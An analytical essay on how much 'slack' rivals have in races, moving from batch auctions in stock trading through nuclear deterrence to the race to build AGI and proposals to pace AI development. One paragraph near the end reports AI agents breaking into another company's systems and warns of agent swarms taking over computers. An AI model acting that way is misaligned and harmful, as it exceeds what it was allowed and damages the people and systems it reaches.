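Suppose a dealer is offering 1,000 shares at $10.00 when news makes them worth $10.05, and a fast trader's order arrives one millisecond before a slower trader's. On an ordinary exchange, the fast trader buys all the shares at $10.00 and gains $50, and the slower one gets nothing. If the exchange instead holds an auction every 100 milliseconds, and the orders arrive 40 and 41 milliseconds after the last one, both wait for the next auction. The two traders have to outbid each other, which pushes the price towards $10.05, and the dealer has almost 60 milliseconds to withdraw the old offer.

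The fast trader still wins if its order arrives just in time for an auction that the slower trader and the dealer both miss. With a one-millisecond lead, this happens only if the news falls within a particular millisecond of each 100-millisecond interval. If news arrives at random, that is 1 percent of the time, so the average value of being faster drops from $50 to 50 cents.

| Time between auctions | How often a 1-millisecond lead matters | How often a 0.1-millisecond lead matters |
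|---|---|---|
| 10 milliseconds | 10% | 1% |
| 100 milliseconds | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1 second | 0.1% | 0.01% |

The slides *A Market Design Perspective HFT Debate* describe the result as a shift from competing on speed to competing on price. Computers still do the trading, and people don't have to review it. The interval only has to be long compared with the differences in speed between competitors, so investors give up very little.

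In a letter to the CFTC, Budish, Cramton and Shim argued that batching should also make small flash crashes less likely, because traders would offer to buy and sell more at each price. Batching alone would probably not have prevented the crash of 2010, because the large sale took about 20 minutes, long enough for 12,000 auctions, and a seller that ignores the price can push it down in auctions too. A market may need both batching, which removes the reward for being first, and halts, which give people time to think.

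Even in finance, few exchanges have adopted the idea. Exchanges earn money by selling fast connections, and one that switched alone might lose customers to rivals. Taiwan's stock exchange, which had long matched orders in batches every few seconds, changed to continuous trading in 2020.

### Why rival states cannot copy an exchange

An exchange can impose a delay because every order passes through its computers. Traders don't have to trust each other to wait, because the exchange won't accept an order for an auction that has closed. The exchange can also cancel some of the worst trades afterwards. Two hostile armies have no operator that can make them both wait, and nobody can undo the sinking of a ship.

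Governments could agree to delay their own systems, for example by requiring a person to approve any attack on a command centre. But such a delay would be as hard to verify as the pledges to keep humans in control of nuclear launches. The side that secretly dropped the delay might win a battle, so the temptation to cheat would be larger than in a market with batch auctions, where a millisecond's lead is usually worth nothing.

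Distance is easier to check, because satellites and radars can confirm where aircraft are. If two air forces agree to keep their aircraft at least 300 kilometres apart, an aircraft that flies at 900 kilometres an hour needs 20 minutes to close the gap, however fast its software is. A violation of the agreement also gives some warning. Missiles shorten this delay, and it disappears in cyberspace, where an attack can cross any distance almost at once.

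## Slack in the race to develop AI

A second-strike force gives a country slack because a rival cannot prevent it from retaliating, and the rival knows this. A country with submarines safely at sea can learn that its opponent is building a thousand new missiles and still take a year to decide how to respond.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a mathematical model of the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), finds nothing comparable for AI developers. In its nuclear case, a first strike costs I to carry out and has a probability π of disarming the victim. If it fails, the attacker suffers retaliation that costs D. Attacking is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than

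V* = (I + (1 − π)D)/π

If I is 1 and D is 100, an attacker with a 90 percent chance of success needs a prize worth about 12. With a 10 percent chance, the prize has to be worth 910.

In the model's AGI race, the winner dominates the loser in every domain, so second place is worth almost nothing. A developer who holds back gives up the prize without making a catastrophe less likely, because the rival carries on.

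Both assumptions are open to dispute, and a simple rule illustrates how much depends on the value of second place. Suppose a developer can delay a new model for safety work. The delay lowers the chance of a disaster by r and raises the chance of finishing second by q. If a disaster would cost D, first place is worth W and second place is worth S, the delay is worthwhile if

rD > q(W − S)

Suppose a delay cuts the risk of a disaster by 2 percentage points but raises the risk of losing the race by 30, where a disaster means a loss of 1,000 and winning is worth 100. If second place is worth nothing, the developer expects to gain 20 and lose 30 by waiting, so it rushes. If second place is worth 50, the expected loss falls to 15, so the developer waits. An AI equivalent of the missile submarine would have to raise the value of second place in a way the rival couldn't reverse.

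### Nuclear weapons as protection for the loser

A country that loses the race to AGI may still have nuclear weapons. In November 2025 Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told the 80,000 Hours podcast that these weapons would limit what the winner could do. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and the United States and South Korea together are about a thousand times as rich as North Korea. Neither advantage lets Washington dictate to Russia or North Korea on matters they consider vital, such as their territory or survival.

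To escape this limit, the leader would have to destroy almost all of a rival's weapons, cut them off from their commanders, or intercept whatever the rival launched. AI might help it find submarines and mobile launchers and carry out cyber attacks on command systems, but every part of the attack would have to succeed at once. If the leader had an independent 95 percent chance of success against each of submarines, mobile launchers, silos and command links, it would have an 81 percent chance of success against all four. It could not rehearse the attack or test its malware on the real networks. Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt that a president would risk the country by relying on an AI system to have found every Chinese weapon.

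Missile defence could make up for failures elsewhere, but it is far from able to do so now. The United States has 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, and pimpale estimates that each has a 55 percent chance of hitting its target. Firing four at each warhead would give a 96 percent chance of stopping it, but the interceptors would run out after 11 warheads, and the chance of stopping all 11 would be about 63 percent. One missile submarine can carry up to 200 warheads. Winter-Levy said that Washington was discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and stop a North Korean attack, but not a Russian one.

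In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) replies that a disarming strike is out of reach mainly because it costs too much, and that AI could change this. He expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware by a factor of ten by the mid-2030s, because much of that cost is engineering, testing and paperwork. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, so the defence cannot keep up. If the interceptor cost $100,000 and the rival still paid $1 million for each missile, the defence would win.

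The example needs a hundredfold saving, which is ten times what Pimpale forecasts. A tenfold saving would only make an interceptor as cheap as a missile, and each missile would still take several interceptors. His cost data also make a tenfold saving look hard to reach. At two American rocket companies, research and development accounts for 28 to 48 percent of spending and administration for about 21 percent. If AI did all of that work at no cost, total costs would fall by about half to two-thirds. To reach a tenth of current costs, the companies would also have to cut the cost of building and launching rockets by 70 to 80 percent. Pimpale thinks components can become much cheaper too, since a sensor that sells for over $100,000 may contain parts worth a few thousand. That may be true of specialized parts made in small numbers, but savings that large seem hard to achieve across a whole rocket.

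But a much richer leader might not need the cheaper weapon, so the dispute depends more on time than on price. In his longer scenario, pimpale estimates that a country with a large enough AI lead could be ready to strike within two to five years. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that a new class of missile submarine takes about a decade to build, and that an adversary with AI-accelerated science might find weaknesses faster than such programmes can respond. Winter-Levy and Lalwani answer that many countermeasures are quick and cheap. A country can hang netting over roads, build decoys or drive its launchers faster without advanced AI of its own.

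Some of the leader's progress would also be visible. As with submarine detection, better search software could stay secret, but the leader could not hide the roughly 100,000 orbital interceptors in pimpale's scenario, except perhaps by disguising them as something else. An attacker would probably need both the software and the interceptors, so the trailing state would have some warning.

That notice could itself be dangerous. Pimpale expects states that see their deterrent eroding to build more weapons, shorten their decision times and rely more on launch on warning. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that weaker states might automate their response. The forum essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes a hypothetical in which the United States built a full force of intercontinental missiles in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied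 on bombers. Each side would have been tempted to strike before the balance changed. In reality, progress was slow enough for both to protect their forces.

For now, nuclear weapons make coming second in the race to develop AI much safer for the few states that have them. They guarantee a state's survival but not its markets or influence, and they don't help a company that falls behind. They also give little reassurance to a government that expects that guarantee to end within a few years.

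### How quickly a follower can catch up

A developer could also risk waiting if it could easily catch up later. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average, measured from public release. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites this estimate and suggests adding about two months, because American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them.

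This lag is surprisingly short given that the top American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as their Chinese rivals. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that this advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. It thinks Chinese companies make up about half of that lead through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. ChinaTalk says followers also benefit in other ways, such as buying older training data cheaply, and compares a follower to a cyclist riding in the leader's slipstream.

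A follower's ability to catch up therefore depends partly on what the leader does to prevent it. American companies now hide their models' full reasoning and look for customers who are harvesting answers. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, says early evidence suggests that these measures have cut the harvested data by 90 to 99 percent, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. In programming, the most useful material is hard to hide, because the model makes its edits and runs its tests on the customer's own computer.

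A developer's own resources are more dependable. An offline copy of a finished model protects it from sabotage. Spare computing power also helps. If having sixteen times as much computing power gives a developer a 13-month lead, each doubling adds a little over three months. A company that normally uses half of its chips to serve customers could switch them to research in an emergency and make up about that much time, but it would lose its sales. This estimate is rough because it assumes that the past relationship between computing power and progress will continue.

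Even a perfectly secure model would differ from a missile submarine, because the lead it protects can belong to only one of two rivals. The United States and Russia can both have submarines that nobody can find, and neither is less safe because the other's are hidden. If American companies prevent all copying of their models, they gain time to test them, but the Chinese lag grows to 13 or 14 months and Beijing has more reason to fear being left behind.

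### Buffers and endurance

Countries can also prepare for powerful AI that others build. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when a capability first appears in a leading model and when it spreads to many users. During that time, defenders can prepare for misuse they know is coming.

If Chinese companies match a new American model after about seven months and then publish theirs for anyone to download, the buffer against misuse is also about seven months. That is long enough for a large software company to use the leading model to find flaws in its code and fix them before attackers have a similar tool. It is probably too short for a hospital that has to replace old equipment. Holding a model back from release lengthens the buffer only if defenders can use it in the meantime.

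Jackson questions whether the winner of the race would gain so much so soon. He borrows a distinction between the sprint to build advanced AI and the marathon of putting it to use, in which the benefits arrive over many years. He also claims that accidents will keep reducing those benefits, relying on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that nobody can foresee every way small failures may combine in complex, tightly connected systems. Jackson cites a 2026 survey in which only one in five companies already using AI had mature arrangements for governing autonomous agents.

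If he is right, a country that comes second and copes well with accidents can still do very well, so S is far from zero. But his scenarios deliberately fall between radical abundance and catastrophe, so they leave out the case the preemption model is about, in which the winner becomes strong enough to stop others from competing. Resilience is a good reason not to panic about losing a few months, but not for a government that expects to lose its independence.

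### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a different kind of guarantee in 2025. They expect no great power to let a rival gain sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If one state tried, they expect others to sabotage the project, covertly by spoiling the training of a model or openly by destroying data centres. They called the resulting stand-off "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction.

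In principle, a trailing state that could always stop a rival's final push would not have to race, because the rival could not turn its lead into domination. Sabotaging a training run would also do far less harm than a nuclear strike.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND essay, Mazarr objects that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. The Cold War stayed stable because neither side could gain from striking first, whereas MAIM depends on both sides being ready to do so. Mazarr doubts that either the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He also sees no clear point at which an attack would be justified. A developer that reached superintelligence before the attack could then prevent it.

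This last objection matters most for slack, because sabotage has an unknown deadline, whereas a submarine captain can wait a week and still retaliate. Suppose intelligence analysts expect a rival's breakthrough in 12 months, with a standard deviation of six. A government that wants a 95 percent chance of acting in time has to attack within about two months. If better intelligence reduced the standard deviation to two months, the government could wait almost nine months. Pimpale also thinks that sabotage works only if it comes early, before the rival's advanced systems exist.

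Mazarr proposes instead that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would watch the other's progress closely and keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind. Each would also disperse, harden and duplicate its AI facilities so that an attack would fail.

Hardening targets would remove the reward for a surprise attack, as Wohlstetter and Schelling wanted to do for bombers. It would also remove the trailing state's means of stopping a bid for dominance, so the trailing state would have to trust the leader's promise of restraint. A state that keeps investing to stay level is still racing, though perhaps less desperately. Mazarr answers that progress towards superintelligence will be gradual and uneven, with no single moment when one country gains control. His strategy suits a gradual transition much better than a sudden one.

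### Whether a short lead could become permanent

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. He said this process, known as recursive self-improvement, was starting to happen across the industry.

He can see work that outsiders cannot, but he is also describing his own company's product. Mazarr expects the gains to take years to become practical advantages, because somebody has to validate discoveries and manufacture goods. Pimpale, who takes rapid progress seriously, argues that faster thinking eventually stops helping, because researchers still have to run experiments. He calls this an instance of Amdahl's law. If AI does a share a of the work k times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before,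 research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

1/((1 − a) + a/k)

The table applies this to AI that works ten times as fast as people and converts a seven-month lead into months of progress at the old pace.

| Share of the research that AI does | Speed-up if AI is ten times as fast | Speed-up if AI takes no time at all | Progress in a seven-month lead, at ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 | 13 months |
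| 80% | 3.6 | 5 | 25 months |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 | 48 months |

People can reject the idea of a runaway intelligence explosion and still expect a short lead to matter more as AI does more of the research. If AI does 80 percent of it, a follower seven months behind is missing what used to be two years of progress. The follower can still make up that progress if it gets the same speed-up seven months later. If the leader keeps its best research systems to itself, the gap in months will grow as well.

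A true runaway would be worse for the follower. In a simple model, a system's growth rate rises in proportion to its capability, so its capability approaches infinity at a finite date. Two years before the leader's date, a leader with a seven-month head start is about 1.3 times as capable as the follower. With seven months to go, it is twice as capable, and with one month to go, eight times. In practice, shortages of chips, electricity or experimental data would interrupt this growth, but a government cannot know beforehand whether that will happen before the lead becomes decisive.

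Amodei's claim and Mazarr's are compatible for now. Software research can accelerate while its effects on armies and economies remain slow, and only those effects would make second place intolerable. If they stay slow, a trailing country has years to adapt. The evidence for faster AI research is therefore a reason to worry about how long today's slack will last, but it does not show that the slack is gone.

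### Accidents and revenue

Retaliation deters people who have something to lose, but not a software fault or an AI system that escapes its developer's control. Amodei's other reason for slowing down was the attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. He worries that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with similar tendencies could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

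A developer that is safe from its rivals can still be harmed by their accidents. The same is partly true of nuclear powers, but survivable forces at least make an opponent less likely to start a war in panic. In AI, a careful company reduces the risk from a careless one only if its example, its research or a law changes what the careless one does. The preemption model assumes that one developer's care has no effect on the overall risk, which is too pessimistic because every careful developer also removes one possible source of an accident.

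A company that delays a product may lose sales to a competitor, a pressure that a navy doesn't face while its submarines wait at sea. Anthropic has also had public shareholders since it listed in November. Their first reaction to a delay was mild. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Reuters report that the shares rose about 8 percent in early trading after Anthropic announced a new limit on how it uses its models. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and investors may react differently if a competitor takes the lead.

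On the other hand, a company that comes second can often do well. Several AI companies can sell to the same customers, and none needs a monopoly to survive. Companies hurry more often because of the cost of their data centres and the expectations of their investors than because they have to come first. Long-term funding that did not depend on the next release would give them some slack.

### Slowing down together

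If no developer can build enough slack alone, an authority could make all of them wait, as a stock exchange does with traders. In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development.

Amodei's September essay set out three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, so that the evaluators could check whether the companies were keeping their promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where competition law was an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. He thought even an extra year or two would greatly reduce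 the risk if developers spent it on safety research.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI backed the call, and Altman promised to admit evaluators as well. Governments were less welcoming. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump refused to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". China's Global Times, a state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to preserve American hegemony. The Chinese suspicion is understandable, because Amodei also wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips and stop unauthorized distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. These measures would let American companies slow down without losing their lead, and would make it harder for China to catch up.

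*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) proposes five elements for a law. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, and companies would have to meet safety thresholds before making their models more capable.

The speed limit is the most specific proposal. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait on its own and has delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. The effect of a fixed wait depends on how quickly one model follows another. The table shows how much the pace of new models would fall if all work on the next one stopped during the wait. The actual fall would be smaller because people would keep working with older models.

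| Time to build the next model without a wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 7% slower | 25% slower | 33% slower |
| 90 days | 13% slower | 40% slower | 50% slower |
| 30 days | 32% slower | 67% slower | 75% slower |

A fixed wait therefore has little effect while progress is slow and a much larger one if AI research accelerates, which is when people would most need the time. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a modest sacrifice at the present pace, and six weeks is about a fifth of the average time by which Chinese AI lags.

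Enforcement is the weak point. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes the evaluators but reports that companies have not given them the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. He also doubts that a law could stop a company from writing a risk report that satisfies the rules but hides the problem. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody has yet settled what pacing would mean in practice. Musk thinks research is unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. A company that did this could still use its unreleased models to build better ones, which is why Amodei's waiting period covers internal use.

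Slowing down in one country alone may still be more practical than it sounds. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that American limits would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to copy and less valuable secrets to steal. ChinaTalk similarly concludes that if American companies held each model back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of material to learn from. Limits on computing power would reduce the American lead more. By the earlier estimate, halving American developers' computing power would shorten it by a little over three months.

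These estimates suggest that the United States could wait 60 days, and perhaps longer, and still keep its lead without an agreement with China. They come from supporters of pacing and depend on how much Chinese progress relies on copying, which nobody has measured well. Only the United States would have this slack, since China would still be behind and would have no promise that the United States would use its lead with restraint. The two countries have agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, which could help with accidents but would not limit the speed of either country's research.

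Amodei still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, mainly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Others think pacing is far too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who has proposed a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for people to control. According to Parekh, Democrats take over both houses of Congress in January 2027, which may improve the prospects for some kind of law. But they would need either the president, who has refused to slow down, to sign it or two-thirds of both houses to override his veto.
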